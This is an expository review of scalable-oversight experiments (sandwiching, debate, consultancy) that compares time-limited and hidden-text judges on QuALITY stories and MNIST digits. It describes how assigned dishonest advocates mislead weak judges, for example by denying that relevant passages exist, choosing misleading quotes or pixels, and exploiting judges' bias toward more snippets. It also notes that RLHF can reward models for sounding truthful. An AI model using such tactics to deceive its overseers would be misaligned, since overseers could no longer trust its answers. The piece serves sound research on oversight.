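# Time limits versus hidden information as ways to simulate weak overseers

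## Why researchers weaken the judge on purpose

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors on the task. Supervision here means the human input used to train and check a model, such as marking answers right or wrong, scoring outputs, or writing critiques. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, look for forms of supervision that will keep working after models pass human level.

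Developers usually tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this procedure rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not its answers are true.

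Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which use AI to help human judges. These are hard to test because people who can already check the model's answers don't need the help, and if nobody can check them, nobody can tell whether the remedy worked. Bowman and colleagues, writing when no system broadly exceeded human ability, found that techniques meant for systems that did were often unnecessary and cumbersome on the models they had. Stronger models solve that problem but make the results harder to check, because the further a model gets ahead of every human expert, the fewer of its answers anyone can mark. A useful test therefore needs supervisors who are worse than the model, on questions where someone else can still judge the answers or check them against an answer key.

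### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to stay inside that band. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed a great deal of medical text and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but that tended to write like a random internet user instead. How do you get the good advice out when you know less medicine than the model does, and how would you know that you had? (Go would not have been a useful test case, even though the program AlphaGo Zero played it better than any human, because wins and losses supply a training signal that needs no human judgment.)

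She suggested "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and then looking for a way to help the less capable group match the judgments of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers would. People who are fluent in English but have only a dictionary for French might try to supervise translation between the two languages.

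Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol with three parties:

- **Expert evaluators** have all the skill and knowledge the task demands and judge it in good faith. Their verdict is the best supervision available, and they take no part until the end.
- **The model** has most or all of the skill needed, but nobody can count on it to use that skill as asked.
- **Non-expert participants** understand the task and mean well, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model that does it.

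The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts then grade the result. The researchers repeat this process with different techniques, hoping to find one that succeeds on the first attempt without expert grading, because no one will be available to grade a superhuman system.

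Bowman and colleagues loosened the protocol for their own experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The key saves a lot of trouble, but it limits the experiment to questions that have one agreed answer, and it doesn't measure how well the model might have done under careful expert supervision. Michael and colleagues also rely on a key.

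Sandwiching experiments rely on an inductive step that they cannot check. Success shows that a technique works while the best humans are still ahead of the model, but people worry about the case where they no longer are. In an appendix, Cotra made the working assumption that if similar techniques had helped people at several levels of ability, in several domains, there was no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That seems reasonable for a slight lead but much shakier for a model far ahead of everyone, and she said she was very unsure what a test would look like there. One of her ideas was to use hindsight by training one stock-picking model on the judgments of analysts with the best available assistance and another on actual prices over the following year, then seeing how close the first comes to the second.

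### QuALITY

To create weak judges, researchers need a task that careful people can do but hurried or uninformed people cannot. Most of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

QuALITY contains 6,737 questions on 381 texts, which average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks counted separately). Of the texts, 285 are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Another 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and the remaining 30 are nonfiction from elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues estimate that one of the stories takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

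Freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote ten questions on it, each with four possible answers. Other people then read the text with no time limit, answered the questions, and said whether each one had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues threw out the roughly 12% of questions on which these readers reached no majority, or which most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. The writers earned bonuses for questions that people could not answer by skimming. A question counts as "hard" if most people got it wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. Almost exactly half the questions in the set are hard.

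Most of the questions would be hard to answer with a keyword search. Pang and colleagues sorted 500 of them by hand and found that about a third asked for the best description of something, 31% asked why something happened, and 28% required interpretation (a question can fit more than one category). Hardly any asked about a particular object or place.

Three new readers answered each of 367 questions from 20 of the texts, as a test of how well careful readers do. Their majority answer matched the official one 93.5% of the time (97.0% on the easy half and 89.1% on the hard half). One careful reader would probably do a little worse than this majority vote.

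The best model of 2021 scored 55.4% on QuALITY. Most models then could take in only a few hundred words at once, so a retrieval program picked out sentences adding up to about 300 words, and the model answered from those. The leaderboard on NYU MLL's *QuALITY* page, run by the New York University group behind the dataset, is out of date. It was last updated in September 2024, with 83.1% at the top. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole text and got 91.2%. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), a study of text compression, had six models answer 214 of the questions from the full texts as a baseline. Their scores ranged from 93.0% for Kimi to 97.2% for Google's Gemini. Three careful people voting scored 93.5%, but on a different sample of questions,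 so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini is better. Still, good models now answer these questions about as well as the three people did.

Sandwiching experiments on QuALITY no longer have a group of untimed readers who clearly outperform the best models. Researchers can still run them because the answer key provides the correct answers. But a person judging a 2026 model on one of these stories is weaker only because the experimenters limit their time or access to the story. With the story and half an hour to read it, that person would do about as well as the model.

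### Debate, consultancy, floor and ceiling

One of the shorter questions in the set reads: "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The four options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. The right answer is being lost and alone. (This one comes from the easy half. Experimenters generally prefer hard ones, but it has the advantage of being short.)

Michael and colleagues cut each question to two options, the right answer and the wrong one that untimed readers had most often picked as the best distractor. The options might be "being lost and alone" and "losing his mind". An advocate, either a person or a model, has the story and argues for one answer. The judge has to choose between the answers from a weaker position. The capability gap is the difference between what the judge can do unaided and what the advocates can do.

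In **debate**, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two advocates try to convince the judge of different answers. One argues that Russell most fears being lost and alone, the other that he most fears losing his mind. Each can attack what the other has written. If the second advocate emphasizes a scene in which Russell talks to himself (a scene invented for this example), the first can point to the next paragraph, where he explains that he does it for company. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that an advocate does best by telling the truth when the truth supports its answer, and an advocate with the wrong answer tends to lose.

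In **consultancy**, the judge can question a single advocate, called the consultant, who has no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, and in most later ones, the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so the judge can't win by always agreeing. This also makes consultancy a deliberately bad case of learning from human feedback, because the expert is misleading the person in half of all sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday chatbot use has much the same structure, with one model giving an answer and one person deciding whether to accept it. A real assistant, though, may well be right far more than half the time.

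A judge's score after a debate or a consultancy means little until you know two other numbers. The **floor** is the judge's accuracy with no help. The **ceiling** is accuracy with full access to the text and enough time. Write *f* for the floor, *c* for the ceiling and *a* for the judge's accuracy with help. The share of the possible improvement that the help delivered is then

(*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

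Suppose the ceiling is 90% and judges reach 75% after reading debates. If they would have scored 50% alone, debate has closed 25 of 40 points, or 62.5% of the gap. If they would have scored 70% alone, the same 75% means debate has closed only 5 of 20 points, or 25%.

Floors are also easy to misjudge. Random guessing among four options gets 25%, but the best model that Pang and colleagues tried with only the questions and options got 43.3%. Evidently, some wrong answers can be ruled out without reading the story.

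### Two ways to make a judge weaker

Cotra's examples in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* all used people who lacked a skill, such as non-programmers supervising a coding model. It takes some work to find a task on which the model beats laypeople, experts still beat the model, and the experts' time is affordable. One reader replied that it would be easier to use people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some of the relevant facts. Much of the later work on QuALITY does one or the other.

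A **time-limited judge** may open the whole source text, but has a set time too short to read all of it and must choose where to look. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes. To answer the question about Russell, such a judge can search the story for his name, skim the paragraphs around each hit, and look for "afraid" or "alone". The judge can also check whether a passage that an advocate or assistant mentions is really in the story, and read what comes just before it.

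A **hidden-text judge** never sees the story and learns about it only from what the advocates write and the passages they quote, which the interface can certify as verbatim. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories partly so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Even a judge who has plenty of time and reasons very well cannot work out what happens in a decisive scene if neither advocate mentions it.

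A time limit seems to restrict computation, meaning how much a judge can work out from the available material, while hiding the text seems to restrict knowledge, meaning what material the judge has. The two may overlap, since a judge who skims a story for five minutes also ends up not knowing most of it.

It is also unclear whether limited time or hidden information better matches the situation of people overseeing a superhuman system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues (2024) criticised the hidden-text design because it creates only an information gap, while the gap between people and superhuman AI would probably span reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not use hidden source material. Its judges see the problem and the proposed answer,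 and have to work out whether the answer is right.

Overseers could lack either time or information. Someone checking an AI system's long proof has every line but may be unable to follow the argument before a decision is due. Someone reading the same system's summary of ten thousand internal documents may understand every sentence without knowing what the summary left out. A time limit seems like the better way to simulate overseers if most will face the first problem, and hiding text seems better if most will face the second.

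## Limiting how long the judge may read

A time-limited judge may read any part of the source text in any order, or search it for a word, until time runs out. Then the text disappears and the judge has to answer, sometimes with a few extra seconds to do so. An experimenter can add help, such as quotations, written arguments or a chatbot, but the time the judge spends on it counts toward the same limit.

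The main experiments limit reading to 40 seconds, 90 seconds, or five minutes. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so a person would cover 2–4%, 5–10%, or 17–33% of it in those times. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later chose a three-minute limit in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Researchers also set time limits for judging short, fully visible material. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. People did this well at first, but became slower and less accurate after the model was trained with rewards only for right answers, because its solutions became long and hard to follow. With a 5,000-word story, the judge also has to find the relevant part before thinking about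 it.

### Forty seconds

Pang and colleagues set the shortest reading limit, in the speed test that sorted QuALITY's questions into easy and hard. They recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and screened applicants with a reading test that about 70% failed.

Each person got ten questions in a row, each about a different text. They could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to see the text. The text disappeared after 40 seconds, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. Failing to answer counted as a wrong answer. Five people attempted each question.

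In QuALITY, five people answered each question under a time limit, and they got 48.2% right. One question in ten was a catch question that a single search could settle, such as who spoke a particular line. People got 83.8% of those right, so they were probably trying on the others too. The hard half of QuALITY consists of the questions that at least three of the five got wrong.

The timed readers can't have scored above 40% on the hard half, since at most two of the five answered any question in it correctly. New judges with the same 40 seconds would probably do somewhat better. Five people is a small sample, so some questions must have landed in the hard half because three of the five were unlucky. Anyone who uses the hard questions in a later experiment should measure the floor again instead of assuming it from the label.

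Hurried readers' baseline accuracy also rose during the experiment, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attribute to people finding better ways to search. Over the same period, question writers were getting bonuses and feedback for writing questions that hurried readers would fail, so the questions seem unlikely to have gotten easier. A 19-point gain from practice is large compared with most of the effects in the rest of this section.

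People who had read the texts without a time limit also rated how much of the text each question required. They judged that at least a third of the passage was needed in 26.1% of ratings for hard questions, against 21.7% for easy ones. In about 19% of ratings for hard questions, they judged that a sentence or two was enough. These ratings are noisy, but they suggest that a person could read the part of the text that answers a typical hard question in a minute or two, and that hurried readers fail because they don't know where that part is.

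### Ninety seconds, with arguments

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments help a judge with limited reading time answer questions from a draft of QuALITY. The study cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supporting one option and accompanied by one to three quotations ("snippets") of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their option, and a bigger one if that option was wrong.

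In one question, the judge has to decide what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The right answer is that he didn't realise people in a fancy bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it quoted a real line in which Pond would have liked something more tangible than the watch, and argued that a man who doesn't care for status symbols must be humble. The argument is decent, and a judge would need to know more of the story to reject it confidently.

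The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, and three of them judged each question. After reading the question, they had 90 seconds with the story and then 30 seconds to choose an answer. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it.

Parrish and colleagues had chosen each wrong option because it fooled most hurried readers, because careful readers voted it the best distractor, or for both reasons. They report accuracy separately for the three groups of questions:

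| What the judge had for 90 seconds | Wrong option met both tests | Fooled hurried readers only | Best distractor for careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every column. Adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points in every column, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. If the ceiling is near the 93.5% that untimed readers reach on QuALITY, snippets closed about a fifth of the gap to it on the questions in the first column (5.3 of 25.5 points). This fraction is rough because the 93.5% comes from three people voting on four options.

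The timing data may help explain why the arguments had so little effect. Two 500-character arguments come to about 180 words, which most people would need about 40 seconds to read properly. But the median judge with arguments answered after 57 seconds, and the median judge with only snippets after 54. So judges who had the arguments either skimmed them or gave up most of their searching to read them.

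In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 workers reported using the arguments, and 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Neither group was more accurate. Workers who reported reading the snippets did better than those who didn't. Judges also leaned towards whichever side had more snippets, by about 4 points for each extra one when arguments were present. An advocate could exploit this, because a wrong answer can have plenty of true sentences near it.

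### Five minutes, with rebuttals

Neither side in that experiment responded to the other's arguments, so neither could expose the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had new writers attack the existing arguments. They also chose judges more carefully, recruiting 32 from a freelancing site and keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot that hid the text at first.

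Parrish and colleagues used a pilot to set their time limit. Three quarters of the good judges finished the first pair of arguments within 101 seconds and the story within 195 seconds. These times add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment. Unlike the limit in the 40-second test, this one was meant to give judges adequate time to consider everything on the screen, and was set so that most judges wouldn't reach it.

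Judges answered once after seeing the opening material and again after seeing the rebuttals, with the story available both times. The experiment compared text and snippets with text, snippets and arguments. It had no text-only condition because the earlier study had already shown that snippets help. Leaving that condition out saved money, but without it as a baseline, nobody can tell what share of the gap the snippets or arguments closed.

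The judges answered on a slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first the bonuses made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. When judges turned out to be overconfident, Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better below 75%. These are the results for the first judgment:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
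| Arguments, answer if 60% sure | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| No arguments, answer if 75% sure | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Arguments, answer if 75% sure | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

The rebuttals changed almost nothing. Under the looser rule, second judgments were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with them. Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments, the rebuttals nor the bonus rule had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Judges with arguments were more often confidently wrong than judges without them under the looser rule, but not under the stricter one.

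Paying judges to abstain is a sensible thing to try, since an overseer who knows when they don't know is much more useful than one who guesses, but it worked poorly here. Without arguments, the stricter rule raised abstentions by 15 points, while right answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by 3.4. If the questions in the two rounds were about equally difficult, roughly 77% of the answers that judges now withheld would have been right, compared with 81% of the answers they gave under the looser rule, so they could hardly tell their good answers from their bad ones. With arguments, about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with 78% of those given under the looser rule, so judges picked better moments to abstain. This is the only place in the data where the arguments look useful, and the sample is small.

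The arguments were fairly good. Members of the team read four of the stories and rated the arguments for right answers 7.5 out of 10 on average and those for wrong answers 7.2. They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, and either option could be defended. More rebuttal would not settle such questions for a judge who has only five minutes.

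### Five minutes, with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues also gave people five minutes, but for help their participants could chat with a language model that had the whole story in its context. The model was an ordinary 52-billion-parameter assistant, trained to be helpful and not told which answer to defend, and it often made mistakes. Participants chose from four options. The clock started when they opened the task, and when time ran out the interface submitted whatever answer they had selected.

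Five people each answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it, using the same interface. The results leave out one of the five, for reasons that come up below. For the other four:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, average | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 76.8% |
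| People with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% |
| Careful readers without a limit, majority vote | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues got the model's best result by having it reason through each question 20 times and having a second model pick the reasoning that looked best. The weighted vote combines the four people's answers, giving more weight to people who were more confident.

The average person with the model closed about 63% of the gap between 48.6% and 93.5%. This gain is much larger than any in the experiments with arguments, and practice can't explain it, because people did the unassisted half second. Their average confidence was 75% with the model and 38% without it, and it matched their accuracy better with the model. Voting added 9 points with the model and almost nothing without it.

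In their notes, the participants described using the model as a search engine, asking it a question and then asking for a quotation that contained the answer. Even when the model paraphrased, it tended to mention a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for in the story. They found it much less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up.

This fits the earlier result with snippets, where judges also improved when something took them to the right part of the story. The chatbot probably helped more because judges could ask for another passage when the first was no use, whereas the snippets were fixed. But the two studies differ in so many ways (four options versus two, cooperative help versus adversarial help, five minutes versus 90 seconds) that it's hard to be sure.

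### Was the clock what held judges back?

If the time limit is what makes these judges weak, giving them more time should make them stronger. The evidence on this is odd.

In the 90-second study, the median answer came after 69 seconds when judges had only the text, and sooner with snippets or arguments. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. The limit therefore didn't cut off the typical judgment, although judges were paid per task and so also had a reason to answer quickly.

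A time limit can affect judges even when they answer before it runs out. A judge who has 90 seconds and a 5,000-word story knows they can't read the whole thing, so they try a few searches and read around the hits. After a minute they have run out of good ideas. Another 30 seconds would help them little, but another 20 minutes would help a great deal. Judges who answer early have finished searching, but they chose to search instead of reading because of the limit.

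Parrish and colleagues also varied the time limit, using a separate pool of 55 judges who rated the arguments while the writers were still producing them. They started with 60 seconds, then raised the limit to 90 for half of the next round after judges who were shown arguments complained that they couldn't read them in time. They split the last round between 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy barely changed, and if anything it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Judges had more practice by the later rounds, when the limits were longer, which should have made the extra time look more helpful than it was.

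*Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* reports an experiment in which 39 people read short texts for 30, 60 or 90 seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 59% to 83% as the time increased. Readers with 90 seconds skipped fewer words and reread more often. They read at about 166 words a minute, or about 250 words in 90 seconds, which is most of one of these short texts but about a twentieth of a QuALITY story.

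So a time limit seems to have an effect when it is close to the time the task takes. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 participants used seven documents to write an essay about whether a town should accept a company's offer to deal with water the company had contaminated. People in a pilot with no limit took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers chose 10 minutes as too little and 30 as plenty. Participants who worked without a chatbot, or who got one only near the end, did much better with 30 minutes than with 10.

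In the same experiment, the value of the chatbot's help depended on the time limit. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays (3.80 points for those who had it only at the beginning, against 2.75 for those who never had it). With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to do better. Writing an essay isn't the same as judging an answer, but it seems likely that some of the 28 points that Bowman and colleagues gained from their chatbot came from the model reading quickly and saving people time. The gain would probably be much smaller, or even negative, for judges who had half an hour.

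The three floors are also surprisingly close together. They aren't directly comparable, because two experiments used four options and one used two, but there is a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest. Then accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*na* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

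| | Time with the text | Options | Accuracy with text only | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 40 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 2 | 68.0% | 36% |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |
| Pang and colleagues, majority vote | No limit | 4 | 93.5% | 91% |

By this crude measure, people given seven times as long knew no more of the answers. But the people, the questions and the amount of practice all differed, real judges don't guess at random, and the 68.0% comes from only one of the three groups of questions. Bowman and colleagues also told participants, at least in the instructions for the assisted half, not to read the story from start to finish, which may have discouraged some from trying. Even so, accuracy seems to stay flat for the first few minutes and rise steeply somewhere between five minutes and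 half an hour, once people have time to read the story. None of these experiments tested a limit in that range.

Time limits are therefore a poor way to adjust the size of the capability gap. An experimenter can't get a slightly smaller gap by raising the limit from 60 seconds to 120. Testing a technique at several gap sizes would require limits of perhaps 8, 12 and 20 minutes per question, which gets expensive.

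Judges need so much time partly because they get only one question per story. The careful readers who checked QuALITY read a text once and then answered all 20 questions about it, plus three rating questions for each, in 50 to 60 minutes. That is three minutes or less per question, compared with the five minutes that Bowman and colleagues allowed. The readers' answers agreed with the official ones 91.2% of the time, though their own votes helped decide the official answers. So a judge who answers 20 questions about one story can get near the ceiling in less time than a judge who gets 20 different stories and has to start again with each one.

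One of the five participants in Bowman and colleagues' study scored 89% on QuALITY without any help, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with this person suggested an unusual talent for speed-reading. They excluded the participant because 89% was better than the model's best result, and the design requires judges who lack something the model can supply.

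Reading a 5,000-word story in five minutes would take 1,000 words a minute, three to six times the normal pace. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* summarises an early experiment by Just and Carpenter in which people who skimmed went about two and a half times as fast as people who read normally, looking at fewer words and spending less time on each. At that rate a person would cover between 40% and 80% of a typical story in five minutes, and a fast skimmer could finish one of the shorter ones, so the score is surprising but not absurd.

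Under the five-minute limit, this person scored about 5 points below the careful readers' 93.5%, and the other four scored about 45 points below it. Including all five would have raised the average floor to close to 57%. Bowman and colleagues list the exclusion as a limitation of their study, since removing people who do well alone makes it harder to notice when the model doesn't help. The exclusion also lowers the floor, because they chose whom to drop by looking at the unassisted scores.

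A sample of five people is too small to show how common such readers are, but one in five is too many to dismiss as an outlier. It would be better to measure reading speed on separate texts before the experiment and give each judge a fixed fraction of the time they would need. The limit would then be roughly equally tight for everyone, though judges would still differ in how well they search. Those differences seem to be real, since in the single-turn study, workers who did well with only the text also tended to do well with arguments (a correlation of 0.43).

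## Withholding the text from the judge

A judge who knows the story only through the advocates can think about the question for as long as they like. Reading speed hardly matters, so the design avoids the problem that Bowman and colleagues had with their speed-reading participant.

### A few pixels of a handwritten digit

Withholding information from the judge goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018), the paper that proposed debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted to test debate on systems more capable than their judges, but most systems at the time were weaker than people. So they gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't see, and limited how much of it the debaters could pass on. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

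The experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and every player was a program. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels, picked at random. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

Both debaters see the whole image. One announces the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns uncovering bright pixels until the judge has seen four or six. Neither can lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater can pick pixels that happen to fit the false digit. The judge then chooses whichever of the two digits fits the pixels better. The debaters choose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations against the judge.

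The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. It was credited with an image only if it would have beaten a liar arguing for any of the nine false digits, which is about as demanding as having the judge name the digit out of ten. With six pixels, the same judge was therefore about 30 points more accurate just because two opponents had chosen them.

Requiring the liar to name a digit first mattered a lot. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge chose any wrong one. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

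Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could only uncover bright pixels. The strokes of a 5 mostly overlap those of an 8, so almost any pixel the honest debater reveals also fits the lie. A dark pixel where the 8 should have a stroke would expose the lie, but debaters couldn't reveal one. Debates about stories have a similar difficulty. A debater can quote what a character says, but no single quotation can show that the character never says something.

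"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a website where people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. An honest debater can say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. If the colour is wrong, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't reveal it effectively accepts the claim. Debates can still be long, because the debaters only have to reveal their pixel when they disagree about a fact the judge can see.

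### The protocol with stories

Michael and colleagues applied this design to QuALITY. A session of debate goes as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and two answers, and states how likely each one is.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, updates the probabilities, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.
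4. The debaters reply one after the other, so that debater B can respond to what debater A has just written. Then the judge takes another turn.

The judge sees neither speech until both debaters have finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

A debater's speech can have up to 750 characters, or about 130 words. Up to 250 of those characters can be certified quotes, which the interface highlights. A consultant's limits are twice as high, so the judge can see the same amount per round in debate and consultancy. The average story had 27,700 characters, so the quotes in one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of it.

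The judge's score for a session is

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who gives the right answer 90% scores −0.15 before the penalty, and one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores −3.32. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

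Judges lose points for each round because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer be weak. The penalty is small. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.47, and another round makes up for its penalty if it brings them to about 91.5%. Debaters score log₂ of the probability the judge assigns to their answer, with no penalty for length, because one would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

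Nineteen people took part, both as debaters and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. They were paid by the hour, and the scores affected only their places on a leaderboard.

The researchers kept only questions from the hard half of QuALITY that every careful reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right before reading any arguments, so they seem to have had little idea which was correct.

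### Results and mistakes

The researchers collected 413 sessions. In some of them, GPT-4 took the place of the human advocates, but the judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
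| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling at about 92.5% by asking the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. If the floor is 50%, human debate closed 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and human consultancy closed 56%.

The 10-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). The researchers added consultancy in June, four months after they started collecting debates, so the two didn't run side by side with the same mix of people. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the difference from this experiment alone.

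The average scores look low given how accurate the judges were. A judge who immediately answered 50/50 would have scored −1, which is higher than the average in every condition except human debate. Judges of human consultancies averaged below −1 even though they picked the right answer about three quarters of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the low scores, and the rest comes from judges who were very confident in wrong answers.

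Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters (less than 200 words). Human consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing very little of the text, probably because each debater had an incentive to find the passages that mattered most.

GPT-4 was a poor advocate. It quoted about a third as much new text as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. The 80% judge accuracy for GPT-4 consultancy is therefore probably due more to GPT-4's weakness at deception than to the merits of consultancy.

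The researchers reviewed the human sessions that ended in a wrong judgment and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. Based on the percentages they report, about 25 consultancies and 24 debates ended this way.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges asked consultants to extend a quotation, or to quote from parts of the story they hadn't mentioned, sometimes picked at random. But a consultant could reply that the text contained nothing relevant, and the judge had no way to check.

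That mistake can hardly happen in a debate, because the opponent wants the judge to see the missing passage. The most common problem in failed debates (46%) was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before any rebuttals. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these errors, although better debaters arguing for the wrong answer would presumably cause new ones.

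Michael and colleagues suggest that the larger gap between judge and debaters is one reason debate helped in their experiment but not in those of Parrish and colleagues. They consider hidden text the closer simulation of judging a far more knowledgeable system.

### Models as advocates and as judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only language models as advocates, which let them run far more sessions and vary the advocates' skill. The questions again came from hard science fiction stories in QuALITY, with two options each. Each session lasted three rounds, and the whole transcript was limited to 900 words, whether it had one advocate or two.

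The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their answers. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The researchers also measured a floor for both human and model judges, and a ceiling for the models.

| What the judge had | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
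| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Whole story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The study didn't test people with the whole story. The 89% is what careful readers scored on the hard half of QuALITY in general, and the ceiling here is probably higher because every careful reader had answered these questions correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap for people if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%. It closed 62% for the model judge.

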